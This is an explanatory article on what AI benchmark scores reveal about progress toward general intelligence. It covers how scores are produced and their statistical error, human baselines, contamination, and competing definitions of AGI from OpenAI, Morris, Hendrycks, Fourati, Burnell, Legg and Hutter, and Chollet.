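# What AI benchmark scores show about the distance to general intelligence

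## What a benchmark is and how a score is produced

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule and stated test conditions. Companies and researchers often cite benchmark scores as evidence of how near AI systems are to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system with general rather than narrow intelligence, though definitions differ. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model with record scores on many benchmarks. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "I think we're there" but left readers to decide for themselves, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). Three days later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, congratulated OpenAI in a post on X that said "AGI has arrived" (Fox Business, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). TechSpot (2026)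 noted that this was his second such declaration that year. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs a much-cited test called ARC-AGI-3, had measured Astra at 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around the model. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation declined to call the model AGI.

### How a language model answers

Astra is a language model, which means it reads and writes text as tokens, units that are often part of a word. For example, "unfamiliar" might be split into "un", "famil" and "iar". Training sets the model's internal numbers. Running the trained model to get an answer is called inference, and it produces one token at a time. The model takes in all the tokens so far and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Software then picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, and adds it to the text. This repeats with the longer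 text until the model produces a token that marks the end. Because of the random draw, the same model can get the same question right on one run and wrong on the next.

Many current models write out reasoning before they answer. They generate this reasoning as tokens, the same way they generate the answer, and can build on it much as a person can build on an intermediate result on paper. Reasoning takes time and costs money. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a price of $50 per million output tokens, so 400 tokens cost two cents and 40,000 tokens cost $2. A setting called reasoning effort controls how much a model reasons, and ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels, from "none" to "max".

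A language model only takes in tokens and produces more tokens. The software around it, called the harness, does everything else in a test. It handles the model's prompts, memory, tools and actions. When the model answers only once, the harness just sends the question and extracts the answer from the model's output.

An agent works in a loop. The model writes an action, such as a mouse click or a line of code. The harness carries it out and returns the result, which might be a new screenshot or an error message, and the model then writes its next action. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is finished or hits a limit. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, OpenAI estimated from simulations that Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task. A model can take in only so many tokens at once, so on tasks this long the harness may let it keep notes or may replace older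 material with a summary. If the summary omits a detail, the model may not have access to it for the rest of the task.

### Making a score

Suppose a small team wants to measure skill at counting problems and writes 43 of them. (FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems in OpenAI's results table, is about that size.) One of the team's problems, far easier than anything in FrontierMath, is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 that are not divisible by 2, 3 or 5.

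The item needs an answer key. From 1,000 the author subtracts the 500 multiples of 2, the 333 multiples of 3 and the 200 multiples of 5. This removes the multiples of 6, 10 and 15 more than once, so the author adds back 166, 100 and 66. That puts the 33 multiples of 30 back in the count, so the author subtracts them again, which leaves 266. An author who forgot the last step would put 299 in the key, and the benchmark would mark every correct answer to this item as wrong.

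The team must then set the test conditions, including whether the model may run code, its reasoning effort, the token limit and the number of attempts. With code, the model can solve the item using a three-line program, so the item tests something else. OpenAI's table shows how much these choices can affect scores and how much they vary. It lists one exam "with tools" and a screen-reading test with "no tools", and for each benchmark it gives the highest score at any effort level. On SRE-Bench, where a model has to work out what a program does without its source code, Astra's success rate was 88.0% with one try per task and 99.2% with four.

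Suppose the team allows one attempt and no tools. The harness sends the model the question and an instruction to put the final number alone on the last line. The model writes about 600 tokens of reasoning and ends with "266".

A script compares the last line with the key and awards 1 point. If the model had ended with "there are 266 such numbers", a strict script would have given it 0 because of the format, even though the arithmetic was right. Tasks without a single short answer need other grading methods. OpenAI reports a version of OSWorld 2.0 that gives partial credit, and it used another language model, GPT-5.4, to grade answers on HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark.

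The last step is to average the results across all items. If the model solves 22 of the 43 items, its score is 51.2%, and each item is worth 2.3 percentage points. The average doesn't show how the model reached 266, and it counts a near miss the same as a nonsensical answer.

The team in this example tests somebody else's model, but developers often test their own models and publish the results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, warns that nonstandard prompting makes comparisons between models unreliable, and that some models have done worse in independent tests than in their developers' reports. Published figures may also change. A Fortune reporter compared archived snapshots of the Astra launch post and found that five figures had changed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The reported hallucination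 rate, for instance, went from 4.2% to 2% and back.

### Sampling error and repeated runs

A score near 50% on these 43 items does not establish that the model solves half of all such problems. With a different 43 the score would have come out differently, and statistics gives an estimate of how differently. Treat the items as independent draws from a large pool of similar problems, of which the model solves a share p. Each item then contributes 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which has a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging over n items divides the variance by n, and the square root of the result is the standard error:

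standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 43 items with half of them solved, the standard error is √(0.25/43) = 0.076, or about 7.6 percentage points. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors in each direction, from about 35% to 65%. If one model scores 45% on this benchmark and another 55%, they may well be equally good. When both have taken the same items, comparing them item by item is usually more precise, since an unluckily hard selection lowers both scores. Halving the standard error to 3.8 points takes four times as many items, or 172.

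The standard error formula fails for scores near 0% or 100%. It gives a model that solves 43 out of 43 problems an error of zero, yet a model that solves 93% of such problems would still get all 43 right about one time in twenty. The formula also accounts only for chance in which problems were selected, so a wrong answer key distorts the score however small the standard error is. Stanford HAI notes that audits of widely used benchmarks found many that did not report statistical significance.

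Random sampling of tokens also adds noise to the score, which the team can reduce by running the test several times. If the model answers 266 to the divisibility item in seven of ten runs, the item contributes 0.7 instead of the 1 or 0 it would contribute in a single run. Repetition doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from which 43 problems are on the test. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of solving each item in one half of the test and a 10% chance for each item in the other half. The variance of 0.25 per item then consists of 0.16 from differences between items and 0.09 from chance within them. Ten runs reduce the 0.09 to 0.009 but leave the 0.16 unchanged, so the standard error falls from 7.6 points to 6.3, and further runs can't bring it below 6.1.

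The score depends on how the team combines the ten runs. Averaging them estimates how often the model succeeds, while counting an item as solved if any run succeeds measures how many items the model solves at least once in ten attempts. The difference between the two shows how much repeated attempts help. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9% of SRE-Bench in a single attempt and 68.7% in four. If each attempt at every task had an independent 55.9% chance of success, four attempts would have brought it to 96%. Most of the tasks it missed in one attempt were therefore still unsolved after four.

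Reporting only the best run is harder to defend because it inflates the score. If a model has a 50% chance of getting each of the 43 items right, it will average about 50% over six runs, but its best run will typically score near 60%. A developer who tests a model at several effort levels and reports only the highest score also inflates the result, by an unknown amount.

### Human baselines

Comparing a model's score of 51% with people requires a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. The baseline depends heavily on who is tested and under what conditions. Perhaps thirteen of twenty mathematics students would find the 266 with paper and half an hour, while perhaps one of twenty passers-by would find it in two minutes. A table could report either result as "human performance". The students' 65% also has a standard error of about 11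 points.

ARC Prize has built its human baselines in three different ways. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the foundation's competition, describes the first two. For ARC-AGI-1, two people attempted the private tasks, scored 97% and 98%, and together solved every task. For ARC-AGI-2, between 2 and 10 members of the public attempted each task, and at least two people solved each task in the final set. It is fair to say that people can solve all of ARC-AGI-2, but this doesn't mean that a typical person would score 100%.

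ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions. To set a human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and paid them $115 per 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among players who completed that level. Because this excludes players who got stuck, a model that needs fewer actions than the baseline has beaten the typical successful player, which is harder than beating the typical player.

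### Private test sets and saturation

Once the team posts its 43 problems on the web, they may end up in the training data of the next model. This contamination means a model might produce 266 from memory. Developers can also tune a model, knowingly or not, to the kind of item they have seen. The usual defence is to keep the test items private. ARC Prize publishes some tasks for practice but reports state-of-the-art scores only on what it calls its semi-private and private sets.

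To test a model that runs on a company's servers, the tester has to send the test items there, so the company could see them even if they are unpublished. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores, for example, come from a semi-private set. Private items are also harder for outsiders to check, so a wrong answer in the key could go uncorrected for a long time.

Even a well-guarded benchmark eventually saturates, meaning that scores get so near the maximum that it no longer separates one system from another. Stanford HAI finds that tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate in months. On GPQA Diamond, for example, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the six models in OpenAI's table score between 92.6% and 96.0%. At 95%, the standard error for 198 questions is about 1.5 points, so chance could explain most of that ranking, and some of the remaining errors may come from faulty questions. A saturated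 benchmark still shows that models can do the tasks it contains, but not how far their abilities extend beyond them.

### From a score to a claim about general intelligence

Suppose the next model solves 41 of the 43 counting problems and its developer announces that it is generally intelligent. Judging that claim requires a definition of general intelligence. OpenAI's definition concerns economically valuable work, and ARC Prize's concerns how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Counting problems don't obviously measure either. The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, observed in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a threshold for their September 2026 claims, and that no generally accepted test exists. Asked at the launch briefing whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called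 the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

After defining general intelligence, the developer has to show that the test conditions fit the definition. Effort, number of attempts, tools and harness all affect the score, and a system that needs a specially built harness for each kind of task may not be general in the sense intended. The test items also have to have correct answer keys, be free of leaks, and require the defined ability rather than allow a shortcut.

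A rise from 51% to 95% on counting problems does not mean that a model has covered 44% of any distance to general intelligence, and it is not obvious how to add those points to points from a coding test. Stanford HAI puts different benchmarks on one chart by converting scores into percentages of the human baseline, so that 105% means 5% better than people. This method depends entirely on the baselines. The developer therefore also needs a comparison with people, under conditions close enough to the model's to be fair and on tasks that resemble what people actually do, and testing twenty students on a page of counting problems would not be enough.

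## Defining general intelligence by what a system can do

Many definitions of AGI specify what a system must be able to do but not how it does it, while others look at how efficiently it learns new skills. A definition by performance needs a range of tasks and usually a group of people to compare the system with, and changing either can change whether the same system qualifies. An imaginary office assistant might draft contracts, reconcile accounts and write code better than 90% of the professionals who do this work. It can follow new instructions for the rest of the day, but by the next morning it has lost them and everything else it learned. Some definitions would count it as AGI and others would not.

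### The first uses of the term

Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026). He meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can serve in almost any operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Shane Legg, one of Burnell's co-authors, independently coined the same term in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. The book, published in 2007, described AGI as systems with some self-understanding and self-control that solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and that can learn to solve problems they had no knowledge of when they were built.

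Neither definition gives a way to measure how close a system has come to meeting it. Gubrud's would probably exclude the office assistant, because a lawsuit or a building project can run for months and whoever handles it has to remember what happened earlier. The definition in Goertzel's book requires learning but sets no minimum for how long a system must retain what it learns, so an assistant that learns a new spreadsheet format each morning and forgets it each night could satisfy it.

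### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's April 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition sets a threshold, but "most" could refer to occupations, working hours or wages. The office assistant does best on a count of individual tasks, because a lot of office work needs only a file and a set of instructions. It does worse on a count of whole jobs, because most jobs soon draw on something the worker learned earlier.

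In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd takes the economic definition to mean that an employer would prefer an AI to a person for almost any job, and he considers it clearly unmet. He was writing when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was current, and newer models have since replaced it. He also answers the common objection that the raw intelligence already exists and only the software around it is missing. He replies that some of the gaps look like missing skills, and that if nobody has built the software yet, nobody has built AGI yet either.

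For several years, OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, which began in 2019, included a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) traces the clause's history in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The Information reported in December 2024 that, according to documents OpenAI had given to investors, a 2023 agreement replaced the charter's wording with a financial test. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

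The office assistant might well pass that test, but so might a product that nobody would call intelligent. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out that narrow technologies such as the iPhone can generate billions in economic value.

In October 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced revised terms with OpenAI, under which an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. If the panel confirmed the declaration, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel's confirmation or 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to the models and products would last through 2032 in any case. The announcement did not give the panel's criteria.

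The panel never became important, because the two companies rewrote the agreement again on 27 April 2026. Under the current terms, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence through 2032. The announcement by Microsoft (2026) does not mention AGI. Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause had ended, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported that it was gone. According to the report that Siegler quotes, Brockman noted at the Astra launch in September that the term AGI no longer had a contractual trigger. OpenAI's charter was still on its website in June 2026, although the company had published new principles in April that put less weight on AGI, according to Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s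 what’s changing*.

### Levels of performance and generality

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), a group at Google DeepMind, avoid a single finish line. Their paper, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, places systems in a grid with performance on one axis and generality on the other. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives the thresholds for performance:

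| Level | Performance |
| --- | --- |
| 0, No AI | none |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4, Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5, Superhuman | better than everyone |

The other axis separates narrow systems from general ones. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces part of the grid, which lists the chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo as narrow systems at the Virtuoso level and marks general systems at that level as "not yet achieved".

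The grid makes some arguments about AGI easier to settle. Even a general system that does no better than unskilled people counts as Emerging AGI. Two people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may therefore agree on where a system belongs in the grid and disagree only about which level should count as AGI. Morris and colleagues also judge systems by their potential, so a system gets credit for a job it could do even if no company uses it for that job.

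Placing a real system in the grid, however, requires a list of tasks. *Researchers propose a taxonomy for artificial general intelligence*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, notes that Morris and colleagues name kinds of task, such as linguistic, mathematical, social and creative ones, but not the tasks themselves. It also reports that general systems must be able to learn new skills. This makes the office assistant hard to place. Its office work is at the Expert level, but raters might disagree about whether learning that lasts a day is enough to put it in the general column.

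### A percentage from ten abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a "well-educated adult". To quantify this, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that underlies most major intelligence tests. Psychologists built it using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

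From this theory Hendrycks and colleagues derive ten broad abilities and leave out physical ones such as motor skill and touch. Each of the ten is worth 10 points, so that a system with full marks scores 100%, which they equate with AGI. They divide the points among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, gives 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction, 2 for attributing mental states to others, 1 for planning and 1 for working out an unstated rule from feedback. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, got full marks for deduction, mental states and planning, half marks for induction and nothing for the unstated rule, which makes 7. The full results compare it with GPT-4, from 2023:

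| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues call such a profile jagged, meaning the system is very strong in some areas and very weak in others. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none in storing new memories. The memory tests included questions like "What topic did we discuss yesterday with her?", which almost any adult can answer. A high score on a mathematics benchmark is therefore weak evidence about the rest of a system's profile. It is stronger evidence in people, because those who do well on one kind of cognitive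 test tend to do well on others.

Of the 30 points between the two models, 13 are for mathematics and reasoning, and 10 are for images and sound, which GPT-4 could not process in this assessment. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed contributed nothing to the difference. Anyone projecting the total forward from 27 and 57 would therefore be assuming that progress will spread to abilities whose scores did not rise.

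The published scores don't make clear whether it has spread since then. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' web page for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) also relies on the 2025 scores. The 57% therefore measures an older model and can't be used as an estimate for Astra.

The percentage depends on several judgments. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks, which anyone can grade by hand with the best tests available. They accept that graders may reach different totals and that other weights would be reasonable. Doubling the weight of memory storage to 20% and shrinking the others to fit would lower GPT-5's total from 57% to 51%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a broader version of this criticism. Proponents of the approach cannot revise the underlying psychological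 theory to suit a verdict, but they decide how to adapt human tests to machines, what memory conditions to allow and how to combine the scores.

A score of 100% is also a higher bar than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues say that it represents a highly proficient person who has mastered all the tested abilities, and that a college degree would not be enough.

The office assistant can score at most 90%, because it gets no points for memory storage. It is not AGI by this definition, though the total makes it look close. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss a system that scores 90% and warn that a kind of amnesia would severely limit it. They therefore recommend reporting the whole profile along with the total.

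### Whether strengths may offset gaps

Suppose a system scores 90% on nine abilities and 0% on the tenth. Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean, which adds the scores and divides by ten, and this gives 81%. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root of the product. One zero makes the whole product zero, so the geometric mean is 0%. The harmonic mean, which is ten divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, is stricter still. The three means respond very differently as the weakest ability improves while the other nine stay at 90%:

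| Weakest ability | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 81% | 57% | 9% |
| 10% | 82% | 72% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the arithmetic mean because it lets strengths offset gaps. He argues that a system with no long-term memory isn't general, however good it is at mathematics. He notes that weak working memory or slow processing can hold back reasoning in people, and that the weakest component often limits a whole machine. Hendrycks and colleagues agree with much of this and compare the mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, but their main score is still an average.

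Fourati's alternative uses a family of means with one adjustable exponent, p. For scores s₁ to sₙ it is

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p)

With p = 1, Mₚ is the arithmetic mean, and with p = −1 it is the harmonic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and for very large negative values it approaches the lowest score. Lowering p reduces how much high scores can make up for low ones. Fourati averages Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1 instead of choosing one. The system with nine scores of 90% and one zero gets roughly a third on this measure. GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%. Fourati gives GPT-5's arithmetic mean as 58%, one percentage point above the current figure.

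His table also gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, even though one of its scores is zero, because he replaces every zero with one millionth to keep the mean from being zero. In the example with nine scores of 90%, written as fractions, the same replacement raises the geometric mean from zero to 23%, and one billionth would raise it to 11%. The average over p depends much less on this choice.

In support of the measure, Fourati notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak evidence because a percentage of ARC-AGI-2's abstract puzzles is not equivalent to a percentage of human cognition. The same model would have scored higher if the benchmark's designers had chosen easier puzzles.

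More seriously, any strict mean depends on how one divides the mind into abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues score long-term memory storage and retrieval separately, but the standard list of abilities cited in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* combines them. If GPT-5's 0% for storage and 40% for retrieval are averaged into a single score of 20%, the geometric mean of the nine scores is 54%, compared with zero for the original ten. The arithmetic mean only rises from 57% to 61%.

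Dividing abilities more finely has the opposite effect. When Fourati recalculates each of the ten scores from its parts with a weighted geometric mean, GPT-5's reasoning score falls from 70% to 19%, mostly because of the single point for working out an unstated rule. He takes this as a sign that even 24% is too generous. But with enough subdivisions, almost any system, and probably almost any person, would have a zero somewhere. Fourati's rule therefore needs a prior argument, separate from the choice of mean, about which abilities are essential.

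A definition can also rule out offsetting entirely. *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper, sorts systems into levels and requires a system to pass a separate threshold in every family of abilities to reach a level. A system's score in each family is its worst result on any set of tests for that family. The office assistant would not reach any level with a threshold for lasting memory. This rule shows which abilities a system lacks, but it hides progress, because a system that improved enormously in nine families would stay at the same level until the tenth caught up.

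### A profile against a sample of people

In a March 2026 paper from Google DeepMind, Burnell and colleagues propose a profile with no overall score. They divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (of speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition means knowledge and control of one's own thinking, and executive functions include planning and suppressing unhelpful responses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic faculties at once. They would measure speed, one of the ten abilities in Hendrycks's list, separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

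Testers first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. They keep the tasks private, and an independent party checks the tasks and results. Then a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to an American high-school diploma. Finally, the testers calculate the share of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty. A system might be at the 95th percentile for reasoning and the 20th for learning.

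This addresses what Burnell and colleagues see as a lack of robust comparisons with people in earlier frameworks, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues. A general sample can give a very different result from a skilled one. Suppose 1% of adults are trained to draft contracts, and a system drafts them better than every untrained adult and 20% of the trained ones. It is at the 99th percentile of the general sample but at the 20th percentile of skilled adults, the group that Morris and colleagues use.

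Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the median on all ten faculties as likely to perform well in many real-world contexts. If people's scores were normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two faculties, only about one person in eleven would meet that standard. A system could therefore miss it and still have a better profile than most of the people sampled. Burnell and colleagues treat a score below the median on even one faculty as a significant weakness, a strict rule consistent with Fourati's objection.

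The profiles in Burnell and colleagues' paper are of hypothetical systems. Good tests exist for some faculties, such as perception and problem solving, but the paper identifies large gaps in the tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. Many existing tests are public and therefore open to contamination, and Burnell and colleagues report that they are working with academic researchers on private ones. They also acknowledge that researchers have yet to establish how much a weakness in each faculty matters for practical work.

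The office assistant, which remembers nothing the next morning, would probably fall below the median for memory and perhaps for learning. But a developer could have it write notes to a file each evening and read them each morning. Hendrycks and colleagues would be wary of this, because they use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds that hide a missing ability, such as keeping months of material in the text a model reads or having it search a database. These workarounds are costly and, they argue, fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. They would prefer something like a module that keeps adjusting the model's internal numbers as it gains experience.

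Burnell and colleagues accept any form of memory and assess only how well the system keeps track of information over time. They would test the assistant as a whole, with its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and users never encounter the model without its tools. They admit that this makes a model's measured intelligence depend on its harness, as if picking up a calculator made a person more intelligent. For example, a test of historical knowledge becomes a test of searching if the system can go online. At the very least, they argue, the people in the comparison should have the same tools, so they should be allowed to take notes if the assistant can keep a notes file.

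## Defining general intelligence by how a system learns

The office assistant from the previous section does expert work, but its results don't show how it learned to do it. It may have worked out how to reconcile accounts from a handful of examples, or its training data may have contained millions of reconciled accounts. Some researchers care more about this difference than about the results, and they define intelligence by how well a system handles tasks that nobody prepared it for, or by how much preparation it needs.

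### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, condensed a range of earlier definitions into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent here is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to them with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins each round and the agent guesses the number of heads, earning a dollar when it is right. Nobody tells the agent whether the coins are fair. It should always guess one if they are, but if they nearly always land heads, a good agent will notice and switch to two.

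The formal definition adds up an agent's results over every environment in a very large set:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
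- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The length depends on a chosen "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those numbers and gives 58 next. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well in the environments with the most weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for the definition.

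Suppose there are only three environments. The first rewards the agent for pressing the left of two buttons, the second rewards it for alternating between them, and the third is chess. One agent is a simple learner that tries things and repeats what pays. The other is a chess program that can only send chess moves, which the first two environments ignore. The complexities in this example are far lower than real ones would be:

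| Environment | Complexity (bits) | Weight | Learner's reward | Chess program's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left button | 3 | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Alternation | 5 | 1/32 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1024 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted sum | | | 0.138 | 0.001 |

The learner scores about 140 times as high as the chess program. The learner loses a little reward in the first two environments while it works out the rules, so slow learning lowers its score. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a very basic learner because it fails at everything except chess.

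The weights depend on an environment's complexity, not its difficulty. For example, an elaborate environment in which every action earns the full reward is complex but trivially easy. Legg and Hutter also concede that people may not score especially high. Much of the human brain processes information from human senses, which doesn't help in most of the environments a program could describe.

### The problem of the reference machine

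Nobody can compute Υ exactly, because finding K(μ) requires checking whether any shorter program describes the same environment. Some of those programs run forever, and no general method can identify all of them. Legg and Hutter accept this because they wanted a definition first and a test later. They compare their definition to that of randomness, which mathematicians define as the absence of any pattern, even though a real test can look for only some patterns. A practical test could generate random programs, use them as environments and weight the agent's rewards by program length.

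The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem. If the machine's language includes a short command for chess, chess becomes a simple environment. Switching machines changes the complexity of any object by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. This hardly matters for a file of a billion bits, but in Υ the shortest programs carry most of the weight, and each added bit halves a weight. If chess takes 3 bits on another machine and the left-button game takes 10, the ranking in the example reverses, with the chess program scoring 0.125 and the learner 0.026.

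Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of reference machine could change rankings, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved how large the effect can be if any machine is allowed. They consider an environment where one first action leads to "heaven", with the maximum reward forever, and the other leads to "hell", with no reward ever. If this environment has 99.9% of the weight, every agent that happens to start with the right action scores above 0.999 and every other agent scores below 0.001.

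With similar constructions, they show that any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on some machine. Hutter designed AIXI, a theoretical agent, to maximise expected reward over all these environments. It has the highest possible Υ if the same machine sets both its expectations and the test's weights, but it can score close to zero if different machines set them.

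Leike and Hutter call these contrived machines unnatural, though nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. They note that one could require a short translation to some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. In practice, a tester could rank systems using an ordinary programming language, then check whether the ranking stays the same in another language. If it doesn't, I don't see how either ranking could count as universal.

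### Intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill

An agent could also do well on this measure without learning anything. Leike and Hutter point out that a table of AIXI's actions for the first part of every possible history would come close to the top score, as long as later rewards count for little. Legg and Hutter score agents only on their behaviour, so the table's origin doesn't affect its score.

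*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence by how a system learns, and this definition led to the ARC-AGI tests. Chollet argues that developers can reach almost any level of skill by building in knowledge of the task or adding training data. Chess skill is good evidence of intelligence in people because they must learn the game with abilities that also work elsewhere. It is weaker evidence for Deep Blue, whose programmers worked out how it should play. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, beat top players after 45,000 years' worth of play. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, weaker players found ways to beat it reliably.

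Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some range of tasks. The definition has four main quantities:

- Skill is how well the system performs on a task after its training on that task has ended.
- Priors are the relevant knowledge the system had before that training.
- Experience is the relevant new information it received during training.
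- Generalization difficulty is how much a good solution must differ from the simplest one that would have been perfect in training.

To illustrate the last quantity, Chollet gives a system two labelled points on a line, −0.75 ("false") and 0.15 ("true"). The simplest rule that fits is "true if the number is positive", but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is labelled "true". A program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right, even though it is longer. In Chollet's terms, preparing for new situations can require keeping information that looked useless in training.

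Leaving out some averaging, each task contributes

value of the task × skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

and a system's intelligence is the average over all tasks in the chosen range. Chollet measures the last three quantities by program length, as fractions of the shortest program that solves the task well enough. Priors of 0.2, for example, mean that the system starts with a fifth of the information in that program.

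Now compare two systems that both score 90% on the same puzzles, one after practising on ten and the other after practising on a million similar ones. With invented values for the other quantities, and a task value of 1, the calculation might look like this:

| | Ten puzzles | A million puzzles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skill | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Priors | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Experience | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| Generalization difficulty | 0.5 | 0.1 |
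| Contribution | 0.45 | 0.0225 |

The first system is rated 20 times as intelligent on this task, although both would get the same score on a plain benchmark. Its test was harder relative to its practice, because ten puzzles leave much more to work out than a million do. The systems' experience differs by a factor of less than five because Chollet measures experience by information rather than the number of puzzles. Repeats add nothing to a system's experience once it has absorbed what they contain, but if a slow learner needs the same information again, it counts again each time.

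The number of practice puzzles therefore doesn't show which system learns better. The second system may have needed all million, or it may have learned nothing new after the first ten. Testing it after ten would show which is true.

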